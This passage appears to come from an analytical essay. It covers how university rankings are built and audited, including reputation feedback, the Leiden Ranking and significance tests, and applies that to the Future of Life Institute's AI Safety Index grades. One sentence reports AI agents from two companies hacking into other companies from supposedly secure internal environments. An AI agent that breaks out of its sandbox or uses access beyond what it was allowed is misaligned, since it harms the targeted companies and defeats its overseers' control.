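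Take two equally good universities, A and B. By a fluke, A leads by 10 points in the first survey. Let $R_t$ be A's lead in reputation in year $t$, $Q_t$ its lead on all the other indicators combined, and $w$ the weight of reputation. A's lead in the total score is

$$S_t = wR_t + (1-w)Q_t$$

Respondents then form next year's opinion partly from the published score and partly from what they would have thought anyway:

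$$R_{t+1} = aS_t + (1-a)K_t$$

Here $a$ is the share of their opinion that comes from the ranking, and $K_t$ is the lead they would give A without it. With $w = 1/3$ and $a = 1/2$, A's lead in reputation develops as follows under three assumptions:

| Year | Respondents know both universities well; other indicators are equal | Respondents repeat last year's opinion; other indicators are equal | Respondents repeat last year's opinion; other indicators follow reputation |
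|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 10.0 |

If respondents know that the universities are equally good ($K_t = 0$), the lead shrinks to a sixth of its size every year. If they repeat their earlier answers ($K_t = R_t$), it shrinks to two thirds. In that case the ranking helps, because the fluke didn't affect its other indicators. If these respondents ignored the ranking, A would stay 10 points ahead forever. With these respondents, the lead also lasts forever if citations, income and the other indicators come to match reputation ($Q_t = R_t$), because then nothing in the loop reflects that A and B are equal.

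Real university rankings probably fall between the last two columns. The duplicate papers suggest that citations partly follow prestige, and the grant studies suggest, more weakly, that funding follows earlier success. Pooling several surveys slows any correction further. QS combines five years of nominations and gives less weight to the oldest two, so the latest survey supplies only about 27% of the total if response numbers are steady.

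The result is different if respondents notice only the order of the universities, not the size of the gap. Suppose they know both universities well but always give the higher-ranked one two extra points. If A starts a tenth of a point ahead, its lead grows to two points the next year and stays there. Publishing ranks without scores could therefore turn a negligible difference into a larger, lasting one.

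The compilers of rankings can also protect the existing order. Bowman and Bastedo recount that U.S. News changed its formula in 1999 and the California Institute of Technology jumped from ninth to first. After a backlash, U.S. News returned to its earlier methods the next year. A ranking that puts unexpected universities on top loses credibility, so its compiler has a reason to prefer formulas that confirm what people already believe.

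Surveys could ask respondents only about universities they know well, but Bowman and Bastedo warn that these tend to be the closest competitors of the respondents' own universities. Newspapers obtained U.S. News surveys completed by several American university leaders, and the answers appeared to favour the leaders' own institutions. Hiding names avoids both problems when people can judge the work itself, as Arena voters do when they compare two anonymous replies, but it can't help someone who has to rate a whole university or company.

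## The Leiden Ranking and what scientometricians now recommend

In the 2011/2012 edition of the Leiden Ranking, the University of Göttingen came second in the world for the average citation impact of its papers. It would have come 219th without one paper, George Sheldrick's history of SHELX, a set of computer programs for working out crystal structures. The paper came out in January 2008, and by the end of 2010 other papers had cited it more than 16,000 times.

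The Centre for Science and Technology Studies (CWTS), a group of scientometricians at Leiden University, has published the Leiden Ranking since 2007. *Introducing the Leiden Ranking Open Edition*, a post on the centre's blog, Leiden Madtrics, says that CWTS wanted to show a better way of using publication data than the Shanghai ranking's. The Leiden Ranking uses no reputation surveys or figures from the universities themselves, and it has no overall score. Users choose an indicator and get a list sorted by it. Göttingen's second place therefore came from the way CWTS calculated a single indicator, not from weights, false data or old prestige.

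### Averages and shares

The simplest measure of citation impact is the average number of citations per paper, but it favours universities that specialise in medicine, where citation rates are high. On that measure MIT (14.46) and the University of Massachusetts Medical School (14.37) were almost level, in third and fourth place. Waltman and colleagues, who compiled the ranking, correct for this with the mean normalised citation score:

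$$\text{MNCS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{e_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of papers, $c_i$ is the number of citations to paper $i$, and $e_i$ is the average number of citations to papers of the same field, year and type. A score of 1 is the world average. MIT came first with a score of 2.17, and the medical school came 50th with 1.40.

This correction doesn't protect the average from an extreme value. Suppose a university has 10,000 papers, all at the world average. If one of them gets 5,000 times as many citations as comparable papers, the university's score rises from 1.0 to 1.5. Göttingen scored 2.04 with Sheldrick's paper and 1.09 without it.

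The alternative is to measure the share of a university's papers that are among the most cited 10% of comparable papers. Sheldrick's paper then counts the same as any other paper in the top 10%, and Göttingen ranked 238th. Across the 500 universities in that edition, the two indicators had a correlation of 0.98, and Göttingen was the one clear exception. The 10% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but shares based on the top 5% or top 20% gave nearly the same results. Waltman and colleagues therefore consider the top 10% share the ranking's most important indicator of impact.

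The share gives Göttingen almost no credit for programs that a great many crystallographers found useful. That is acceptable for judging how good Göttingen's papers usually are, but less so for judging how much the university has contributed to science.

### Who gets credit for a joint paper

Many papers have authors at several universities. Full counting gives each university credit for the whole paper. Fractional counting divides the credit, so if two of a paper's five addresses belong to a university, the paper gets a weight of 0.4 in that university's results.

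Waltman and colleagues prefer fractional counting because it keeps the average for organisations at 1. For example, in a world with two universities and three papers, the universities might write one paper together, with a normalised score of 2, and one each alone, with a score of 0.5. The average paper then scores 1. With full counting, each university scores (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, so both appear above the world average. With fractional counting, the joint paper has half the weight of each university's solo paper, and each university scores (0.5 × 2 + 0.5)/1.5 = 1.

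Full counting distorts comparisons because it raises some scores more than others. Joint papers tend to get more citations, and the resulting bonus is about 35% in clinical medicine but under 10% in chemistry, engineering and mathematics. The French university Lille 2, which specialised in health and law, had 15.6% of its papers in the top 10% with full counting and 9.9% with fractional counting. Both figures leave out papers in languages other than English, which fewer people can read and cite. Including them lowers the fractional figure to 6.9%. Together, two technical choices that few readers would notice take the university from well above the world average to well below it.

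### Stability intervals

The Leiden Ranking gives each indicator a stability interval, which shows how much the result depends on particular papers. CWTS calculates the interval by bootstrapping. For a university with $n$ papers, it draws $n$ papers at random from the university's list, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some papers appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the indicator for this resample and repeats the procedure 1,000 times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

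Most universities in the top 50 had narrow intervals because they had published thousands of papers, but the interval for Göttingen's mean normalised citation score ran from 1.06 to 3.95. It was this wide because the score depended heavily on how many times a resample included Sheldrick's paper. A resample misses any given paper about 37% of the time and includes it at least three times about 8% of the time. Each copy of Sheldrick's paper adds about 0.95 to the score, so a resample with no copies scores about 1.09 and one with three scores about 3.94, close to the two ends of the interval. Utrecht University, in 35th place, also had a wide interval, from 1.24 to 1.86, again because of a single paper.

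Readers who see an interval as wide as Göttingen's can tell not to trust the rank, even if they have never heard of SHELX. But a narrow interval doesn't make a result trustworthy. The resampling varies only the set of papers, so Lille 2's interval would not show how much the university's result depends on the counting method, or whether citations are a good measure of research. The ranking's 2025 data file, on CWTS's *Downloads* (2025) page, still includes stability intervals for indicators that don't depend on a university's size.

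### Ten principles

In 2017 CWTS published ten principles for university rankings in general. The list below is abridged from CWTS's *Responsible use* page. The first four concern the design of a ranking, the next three its interpretation and the last three its use.

1. Don't use a generic concept of university performance.
2. Distinguish indicators that depend on size from those that don't.
3. Define universities consistently.
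4. Be transparent enough for users to understand the ranking.
5. Keep the differences between universities in mind when comparing them.
6. Acknowledge uncertainty.
7. Look at the values of the indicators and not only at the ranks.
8. Don't overlook what the ranking fails to cover.
9. Don't assume that criteria for a whole university also suit its departments.
10. Handle rankings with caution, but don't dismiss them as useless.

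The first principle rules out a composite score. CWTS argues that people want different things from universities, so there is no shared idea of the "best" one and no sensible way to weigh good teaching against weaker research.

The second principle is that the number of a university's papers that are highly cited and the share that are highly cited answer different, legitimate questions. The number shows which universities contribute most to science, and the share shows which do well for their size. Like Billaut and colleagues, CWTS objects to combining the two measures. It also admits that size is hard to measure, because countries count staff and funding differently. The Leiden Ranking uses the number of papers to measure size instead, so it can't show which universities get the most out of their staff or money.

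Teaching hospitals make it difficult to define a university. Some belong to a university, others only work with one, and their researchers don't always mention the university on their papers. For the 2011/2012 edition, Waltman and colleagues could count a paper for the University of Cambridge even if it gave only Addenbrooke's Hospital as the address, provided that an author had named the university on at least half of their papers. They estimated that most universities were missing no more than 5% of their papers. A compiler who combines several sources also has to make sure that the staff numbers and the papers refer to the same institution.

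The sixth and seventh principles are reasons to ignore small differences. When CWTS sorted universities by their share of highly cited papers, the university at rank 300 had only 10% fewer than the one at rank 200. Scores differ more from one rank to the next near the top. In the 2011/2012 edition, the mean normalised citation score fell by almost 0.5 between ranks 1 and 10, but by less than 0.1 between ranks 200 and 300. A university can also drop in rank because the list has grown. CWTS (2026) added 24 universities to its latest edition, for a total of 1,618.

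### How large does a difference have to be?

CWTS says that stability intervals capture some of the uncertainty but that readers have to assess much of it intuitively. In *Ten principles for the responsible use of university rankings*, a message to a scientometrics mailing list, Leydesdorff (2017) objected that intuition can be wrong. The stability intervals split the 13 Dutch universities into two groups, with significantly higher shares of highly cited papers in the west of the country than elsewhere, although people in the Netherlands tend to assume that all 13 are about equally good. A different test on the previous year's data gave the same two groups, except for one university.

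Leydesdorff, Bornmann and Mingers (2017), in *Statistical Significance and Effect Sizes of Differences among Research Universities*, developed the objection. They argue that without statistics nobody can tell a difference between groups from variation within them. To compare two universities with $n_1$ and $n_2$ papers, of which shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ are highly cited, they divide the gap by its standard error $s$, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance:

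$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{n_1} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n_2}$$

Here $p$ is the two universities' combined share. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In the 2017 edition, Leiden had a share of 13.8% from 6,368 papers and the University of Amsterdam had 14.5% from 8,519. The size of $z$ is 1.21, so chance could easily explain the gap.

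The stability intervals lead to the same conclusion here, because Leiden's (13.1% to 14.5%) overlaps with Amsterdam's (13.9% to 15.1%). But overlap is a cruder test. Two intervals of plus or minus 0.7 points overlap until the gap reaches 1.4 points, while a difference of about 1.0 is enough to be significant. Overlap also doesn't sort universities into separate groups, since A can overlap with B, and B with C, when A and C don't overlap. Among the 902 universities in the 2017 edition, overlaps linked all but MIT and Rockefeller University into one network.

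One weakness of statistical significance is that it depends on the number of papers. If one university has 10% of its papers in the top group and another has 9%, the difference is significant when each has 8,000 papers but not when each has 3,000. Leydesdorff and colleagues therefore also calculated effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is regardless of the number of papers. By the usual convention, 97.6% of the differences between pairs of universities were small at most. They concluded that it may not be meaningful to divide a country's universities into more than three or four groups. However, they couldn't make sense of the groups they got from effect sizes, which had little in common with the groups based on significance.

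Bornmann and Glänzel (2018), in *Which differences can be expected when two universities in the Leiden Ranking*, compared every pair of 903 universities and found an average gap of 4 percentage points in the share of highly cited papers and 0.34 in the mean normalised citation score. They suggest using these averages as benchmarks and treating only larger gaps as meaningful. The benchmarks are easy to apply, but the usual size of a gap doesn't show how large a gap must be to matter. If every gap shrank by half, the benchmarks would too. They also sort universities into four classes, from poorly to outstandingly cited, which removes small differences within a class but exaggerates them at its borders.

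Leydesdorff is right that the advice to "ignore small differences" can't be followed until someone says how small. But a statistical test can only rule out chance, and the user still has to decide whether a real difference is large enough to matter. In practice, both sides would disregard most differences in rank.

### What the Leiden Manifesto and INORMS add

The Leiden Manifesto, which Hicks and Wouters published with colleagues in *Nature* in 2015, covers research evaluation in general, including decisions about individual researchers. Like DORA, it opposes letting numbers replace judgement. Its first principle is that indicators should support expert assessment and that assessors remain responsible for their decisions.

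The manifesto says more than the ten principles about what happens once an indicator is in use. In the 1990s Australia began to fund universities partly by the number of papers they published, and by 2000 a paper in a refereed journal was worth about 800 Australian dollars. Universities published more papers, but in less-cited journals. The manifesto recommends using several indicators, because a single one invites gaming, and reviewing them regularly. It also recommends that compilers set the rules before the research is complete, and that they let researchers check the data about themselves or pay for an outside audit. Checking can improve the method as well as the data. In 2010 a public debate about one of CWTS's indicators led the centre to change the calculation.

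The International Network of Research Management Societies (INORMS), which represents the people who run universities' research offices, addressed rankers' conduct in more detail. Its *Fair and responsible university assessment* (2022) lists criteria under four headings: good governance, transparency, measuring what matters, and rigour. Rankers should declare conflicts of interest and explain how they manage them. They should publish their income from consulting, advertising and events, so QS, for example, would have to reveal how much it earns from the universities it ranks. They should also say what counts as manipulation and what they will do about it, and make errors easy to correct.

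INORMS then rated six university rankings against its criteria. The exercise was useful, but it can't settle whether composite scores are a good idea, because one of the criteria is that a ranking should not combine indicators. Any ranking with an overall score automatically fails that criterion.

### CoARA, the Barcelona Declaration and open data

Since 2022 many organisations have committed to avoid using rankings of research organisations when they assess research, under an agreement coordinated by the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA). More than 500 had joined by June 2023, according to Universities of The Netherlands' *Ranking the university* (2023), a paper by a group of Dutch experts. The agreement doesn't cover marketing, so a university can sign it and still advertise its rank to students.

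The Barcelona Declaration on Open Research Information, which CWTS helped to start in 2024, is about making data about research open. The Leiden Ranking had always relied on Clarivate's Web of Science, so outsiders could read the method but not check the results. In January 2024 CWTS launched an Open Edition based on OpenAlex, a free database, and published the data and the software. A university can now see which papers CWTS has credited to it. The 2025 release covers over 2,800 universities, according to CWTS. CWTS (2026) announced in July that it would stop using Web of Science data, so the older version ended with the edition of November 4, 2026.

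In the joint statement by CWTS and Clarivate, Ludo Waltman, the centre's scientific director, calls the proprietary model incompatible with openness and transparency. A Clarivate vice president replies that its standards protect customers from untrustworthy sources and unreliable data. That is an advantage if a database would otherwise include papers from fraudulent journals. The choice of database also affects the results. Ranks in the two editions correlate closely, but IREG Observatory's *Open Edition of Leiden Ranking* notes that Harvard, Oxford and Toronto do significantly better in the open version, while Fudan, Zhejiang and Wuhan tend to do better in the older one. In many such cases, this is probably because the two versions credit a university with different papers. A university can use the open data to find this kind of error, although openness doesn't prevent it.

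### Universities that have left

Some universities have stopped sending data to Times Higher Education, which removes them from its table. Utrecht did so in 2023 because it thought rankings put "too much stress on scoring and competition", as Horizons' *Utrecht withdraws from university rankings* reports. Few other Dutch universities followed. Waltman and van Eck, in *Opening the black box of university rankings*, counted 12 still in the table released in October 2024.

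Sorbonne University in Paris stopped submitting data as of 2026. It cited its commitments to CoARA and the Barcelona Declaration and objected that nobody could reproduce the results from open data. Its president, Nathalie Drach-Temam, also said that the indicators favour prestige over student success and the long-term benefits of basic research. The university is also cancelling its Web of Science subscription.

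The private Indian university BITS Pilani withdrew from the Times Higher Education rankings in early 2026. Its head, V. Ramgopal Rao, called the method a "black box", according to Financial Express' *Why BITS Pilani withdrew from the Rankings* (2026). He had led a boycott by several of the Indian Institutes of Technology in 2020, and NDTV's *BITS Pilani withdraws from Times Higher Education rankings over evaluation concerns* names seven institutes that have stayed out. The University of Jordan left because Times Higher Education had changed its method and introduced a paid subscription for a separate ranking on sustainable development. The University of Zurich has also left.

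These twelve universities are a tiny share of the 2026 table, which includes more than 3,100 according to Insight Into Academia's *2026 Global Rankings Reveal Decline for U.S. Universities, Rise for Asia*. Sinar Daily's *Universities push back* says the Indian institutes suffered no measurable loss of reputation, but they were already famous, so a lesser-known university can't count on the same result. Universities also can't leave the Shanghai ranking, which doesn't need their cooperation.

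Few universities leave the rankings because, according to the Dutch experts, one that drops out alone may lose applicants to those that stay. Students from abroad look at rankings, some scholarships require a ranked university, and the Dutch immigration service grants some residence permits only to people from universities in the top 200. Universities of The Netherlands therefore published a plan in stages. At first, each university would use overall rankings only for marketing and be honest about the rankings' limits. Later, Dutch universities would together stop buying the rankers' consulting services and stop giving them email addresses for their surveys. Finally, universities in many countries would stop supplying data to any ranking that isn't fully transparent. The Dutch universities accepted most of the plan, but they won't commit to the last stage until enough others will join them.

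### No overall score, or an audited one?

The main disagreement is over whether to publish an overall score at all, a question the OECD handbook left open. CWTS, INORMS and the Dutch experts oppose publishing one. The alternative is to publish the score with an audit of the kind the handbook describes.

A good argument against an overall score is that universities have different purposes. A university that concentrates on teaching has not failed at anything, but a formula that gives research most of the weight will rank it low. An audit can show how the ranks change with other weights, but not which weights are right. Leiden University (2024) quotes Waltman as saying that CWTS shows figures side by side, "which means we actually make several rankings".

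These opponents are less independent of one another than they look. Waltman compiles the Leiden Ranking, co-wrote the manifesto and was one of the seven Dutch experts. Another of the seven worked on U-Multirank, which has no overall score and which their paper recommends. The paper discloses both connections. INORMS took its rule against composite scores partly from CWTS. Their arguments may still be right, but their agreement is little extra evidence for them.

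One argument for an overall score is that people often have to make a single choice. A student can attend only one university and has to weigh teaching against research somehow. Published weights at least let others criticise one way of doing this. Refusing to publish a score also doesn't stop others from publishing theirs. Leiden Madtrics concedes that the Leiden Ranking never became as visible as the Shanghai, Times Higher Education and QS rankings, so most people still see the scores that CWTS considers meaningless. Compilers can also repair a flawed score. Times Higher Education's *Metric modifications will help maintain rankings quality* (2026) announces a cap on self-citations and changes to the research quality indicators for the 2028 edition, to protect the ranking from manipulation.

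Weights matter less when the indicators agree, as in the Shanghai ranking, but an overall score then adds little information. Readers most need to see the separate results when the indicators disagree. An overall score is therefore easiest to defend when its users share a purpose that can justify the weights and an audit shows that reasonable changes to the method barely alter the ranks. It is hardest to defend as a list of the "best" universities for everybody. U-Multirank tried a compromise by letting users choose the indicators that matter to them, though this takes more effort than looking up a rank.

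### Eight practices for testing a score

The following practices combine recommendations from CWTS, the manifesto and INORMS with the audits that the OECD handbook describes. They are worded to apply to AI safety scores as well. The second practice allows an overall score because the case against one is not strong enough to rule it out in advance.

1. The compiler states what the score measures, who should use it and for what, and which important things it leaves out.
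2. The compiler publishes the result for each indicator. If there is also an overall score, the compiler gives reasons for the weights and shows how the ranks change under other reasonable weights and formulas.
3. The score doesn't mix totals, which grow with size, with rates, which don't.
4. All the data refer to the same thing. In AI this could be a company, a model, or one version of a model with particular safeguards.
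5. The compiler has checked how far one extreme result can move the score, and has decided whether it should. It may be right to limit the effect of one famous paper but wrong to limit the effect of one catastrophic failure.
6. Each score comes with an estimate of its uncertainty, and the compiler doesn't rank one competitor above another when the difference is too small to mean anything.
7. Outsiders can reproduce the score, and the organisations it covers can check and correct their data. If some of the data have to stay secret, an independent auditor checks them.
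8. The compiler discloses any income from the organisations it rates, publishes rules against gaming, and revises or drops indicators that no longer work.

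## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since December 2024. Its AI Safety Index is a scorecard with an overall score, so the audit methods researchers developed for university rankings can be tried on it. The fourth and latest edition, Summer 2026, came out in July.

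### How the institute arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute starts by choosing companies, mostly from the top of Arena's rankings. It also includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which is presumably why the French company Mistral is included. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time of selection, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily. The institute had done the same for Meta in the previous edition.

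Staff then collect evidence on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, and send the companies a survey to fill some of the gaps. They sort the evidence into six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests of the company's main model for dangerous capabilities, by staff and by outsiders |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety test results, privacy, watermarking, incidents and military use |
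| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The company's published plan for identifying and handling severe risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosures, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation |

Seven outside reviewers, all AI researchers or governance specialists, read the evidence and give each company a letter grade per domain, though not every reviewer grades every domain. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0, and a plus or minus moves the grade by about 0.3. It averages the reviewers' numbers to get a domain score, then averages the six domain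 scores with equal weights. It doesn't publish the individual reviewers' grades.

Reviewers grade against absolute standards, so a company can't lose points just because the leader improved, as a university can in the Shanghai ranking. A reviewer who is equally strict with every company doesn't favour any of them within a domain. But strictness can distort comparisons between domains, because different people grade them, and between editions when the panel changes.

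The index weights its domains equally, so an indicator tends to count for more in a domain that has fewer of them. If reviewers weight the indicators within each domain equally, the three on whistleblowing make up 12.5% of the total score, while the four collections of model safety tests make up about 7%. The reviewers may well weight them differently, but readers can't find out how.

These are the Summer 2026 results:

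| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
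| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

An average lets strong domains make up for weak ones. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information helps lift its overall grade to a C+, although reviewers gave it a D+ for existential safety and one called its plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". If the institute used each company's lowest grade instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would fail.

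### Which places survive a change of weights

Going by the letter grades, no set of domain weights can reverse the order of any two of the top four companies. Anthropic does at least as well as OpenAI in every domain, OpenAI does at least as well as Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind beats Meta in all of them.

Meta is safely behind the top three, but it is not safely ahead of every other company. Z.ai and Alibaba both have a C- for Current Harms, while Meta has a D-. If that domain had about 39% of the weight and the others shared the rest equally, Alibaba would tie with Meta.

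Letter grades are also coarser than the scores behind them. The institute rounds averages down to the nearest grade, so a C+ can be anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and an F anything from 0 to just under 0.7. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ for Risk Assessment, but the institute says that OpenAI leads there. Someone who cared only about risk assessment would therefore put OpenAI first. However, even with the largest gap that two C+ grades allow, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic overall only if Risk Assessment had at least about 57% of the total weight.

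Places five to seven are much less secure. The letters convert to these numbers:

| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Current Harms | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Existential Safety | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance & Accountability | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Information Sharing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average of all six | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
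| Average without Current Harms | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Published overall score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

Leaving out the Current Harms domain moves xAI from seventh to fifth. There is a case for doing so, since the domain mixes a model's test results with a company's conduct. But there is a strong case for keeping it, because it is the only domain about harm that has occurred, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to generate sexual images of children.

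The table also shows how much detail is lost in the letter grades. The letters put Alibaba ahead of Z.ai, but the published scores put Z.ai ahead by 0.01. The exact scores behind the letters could also undo xAI's rise to fifth. Depending on which of the Current Harms scores allowed by the letters is removed from the published totals, the remaining average is between 0.65 and 0.72 for Z.ai, 0.64 and 0.71 for Alibaba, and 0.63 and 0.79 for xAI.

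A lead of 0.01 is too small to mean anything. If seven reviewers grade a domain and one of them changes an F to a D-, the company's overall score rises by 0.017. Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the last two editions because its score dropped from 2.31, just above the 2.3 boundary, to 2.28. One passage of the Summer 2026 report still gives it a C+.

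### An exact test on the previous edition

In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute also published the numerical domain scores, so the effect of leaving out a domain can be calculated exactly. The top three companies keep their places whichever domain one drops. The other five change places as follows:

| Domain left out | xAI | Z.ai | Meta | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
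| None | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
| Risk Assessment | 4th | 6th | 5th | 7th | 8th |
| Current Harms | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th= | 7th= |
| Safety Frameworks | 5th= | 4th | 8th | 5th= | 7th |
| Existential Safety | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
| Governance & Accountability | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
| Information Sharing | 5th | 6th | 4th | 7th | 8th |

Meta could rank anywhere from fourth to last, depending on which domain the institute left out. It had a comparatively good safety framework but the worst score for sharing information, so its rank depended on which of these one thought more important. The five companies in those places all scored between 0.98 and 1.17, and listing them as a group would have been more accurate.

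The numerical scores can also be used to estimate each domain's effective importance by squaring its correlation with the overall score, the method the dean used for her staff. The results are 0.97 for Risk Assessment, 0.92 for Governance, 0.91 for Existential Safety, 0.83 for Safety Frameworks, 0.77 for Information Sharing and 0.58 for Current Harms. With only eight companies, these figures mostly reflect the large gap between the top three and the rest. Still, Current Harms, the domain meant to cover demonstrated outcomes, had the weakest correlation with the overall score. A company's rank therefore reflects its testing, plans and governance more than how its models performed.

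### Evidence up to June 3, 2026

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the Summer 2026 edition on June 3 and sent the grading sheets to the reviewers the same day. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), it emerged later that summer that AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. The grades do not reflect these incidents, and the institute still lists the edition as its current one.

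If reviewers had responded to the incidents by giving Anthropic and OpenAI a zero for Current Harms, and nothing else had changed, Anthropic's overall score would have dropped to about 2.2, still the highest. OpenAI's would have dropped to between 1.90 and 1.95, just behind Google DeepMind's. The incidents might also have lowered grades for Existential Safety, since one of its indicators is how well a company monitors and controls its models in internal use. So the cut-off date probably matters more for the companies' grades than for which company comes first.

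The Winter 2025 edition became outdated even faster. The institute stopped collecting evidence on November 8, 2025, and published the edition less than four weeks later, but by then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all released newer models. The institute says so in a note and prints a similar warning with the 2026 edition. Readers who see only the grades in a newspaper will probably miss these warnings.

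The window for evidence has a closing date but no fixed opening date. For example, the sheet on how openly companies discuss extreme risks still includes a warning that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the US Congress in 2023. Looking at a company's record over several years is reasonable, but reviewers have to decide for themselves how much weight to give old statements relative to recent conduct. The sheets also don't always refer to the same version of a company's model. For DeepSeek, the sheet on dangerous capability tests refers to V4, while the sheets on transparency refer to V3.2.

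### What changed between editions

The scores and places in all four editions are as follows:

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (1st) | 2.64 (1st) | 2.67 (1st) | 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (3rd) | 2.10 (2nd) | 2.31 (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (2nd) | 1.76 (3rd) | 2.08 (3rd) | 2.01 (3rd) |
| Meta | 0.65 (6th) | 1.06 (5th) | 1.10 (6th) | 1.32 (4th) |
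| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (4th) | 0.62 (6th) | 1.12 (5th) | 0.88 (5th) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (8th) | 0.87 (6th) |
| xAI | 0.75 (5th) | 1.23 (4th) | 1.17 (4th) | 0.65 (7th) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (7th) | 1.02 (7th) | 0.47 (8th) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (9th) |

The first two columns shouldn't be read as a record of progress, because the two editions didn't measure the same things. The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), had 42 indicators, including carbon offsets and the collection of data from websites. The second had 34. The institute nevertheless headlined its press release *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). OpenAI may have improved, but a change in rank between these editions isn't enough to show it.

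For the third edition, the institute gave reviewers an explanation of how Chinese law affects AI companies, so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by the voluntary documents common in the West. It also added two reviewers, including Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Z.ai's score rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's by 0.65, more than any Western company's. The explanation probably made the comparison fairer. If so, some of the rise must reflect what reviewers knew about the companies rather than anything the companies had done since the summer.

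The fourth edition should be easier to compare with the third, because it kept all 35 indicators and added only two, both under Current Harms. One covers safety incidents and the other covers military use, which the 2024 edition had also included. Two of the eight reviewers left and one joined, so six graded both editions.

In this edition Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Its score went up by 0.22, and its letter grades improved in four domains. Meta had published a fuller safety framework and a long report on the risks of its new model, Muse Spark, and had answered the institute's survey, which it hadn't done for the previous edition. Some of this is better disclosure rather than better conduct. But Meta would have come fourth even without improving, because the five companies now behind it all scored less than its previous score of 1.10.

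xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the new indicators explain little of that. It had already scored only 0.57 for Current Harms, so even a drop to zero there would account for less than a fifth of its total loss. Governance and Information Sharing account for between 44% and 76% of it. xAI didn't answer the survey this time. In the previous edition it had no public whistleblowing policy, but it had used the survey to describe who handled reports and how it protected the people who made them. Its governance grade then fell from D to F. This may be partly because reviewers had less to go on, even if its policy was the same as before.

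Governance grades also fell for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, although the four indicators in that domain were unchanged. Reviewers did mention a case of retaliation against a whistleblower at Alibaba. They had little evidence about the other two companies. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others gave credit for the absence of reported retaliation. It seems more likely that the panel became stricter about missing evidence than that governance at all these companies got worse within seven months.

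The institute could test this explanation without collecting new evidence. It could publish how the six returning reviewers' grades changed in the domains they graded both times. It could also ask the new panel to grade a few of the old evidence sheets without seeing the earlier grades. Finally, it could publish the Current Harms scores with and without the two added indicators.

Scores can also hide real changes. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. One reviewer said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B-, apparently because reviewers thought its framework was the most detailed. A reader who follows only the grades would conclude that Anthropic's safety commitments had become stronger.

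### Points for answering the survey and signing a statement

One of the ten indicators for Information Sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The first edition was stricter and lowered a company's grade for this part by one step if it didn't engage. The argument for the indicator is that the survey brings out useful information. In 2026, for example, the institute asked companies about their financial ties to the outside experts who test their models. But a company that reveals more will already tend to do better on the relevant indicators, so giving it credit for taking part counts some of the same behaviour twice.

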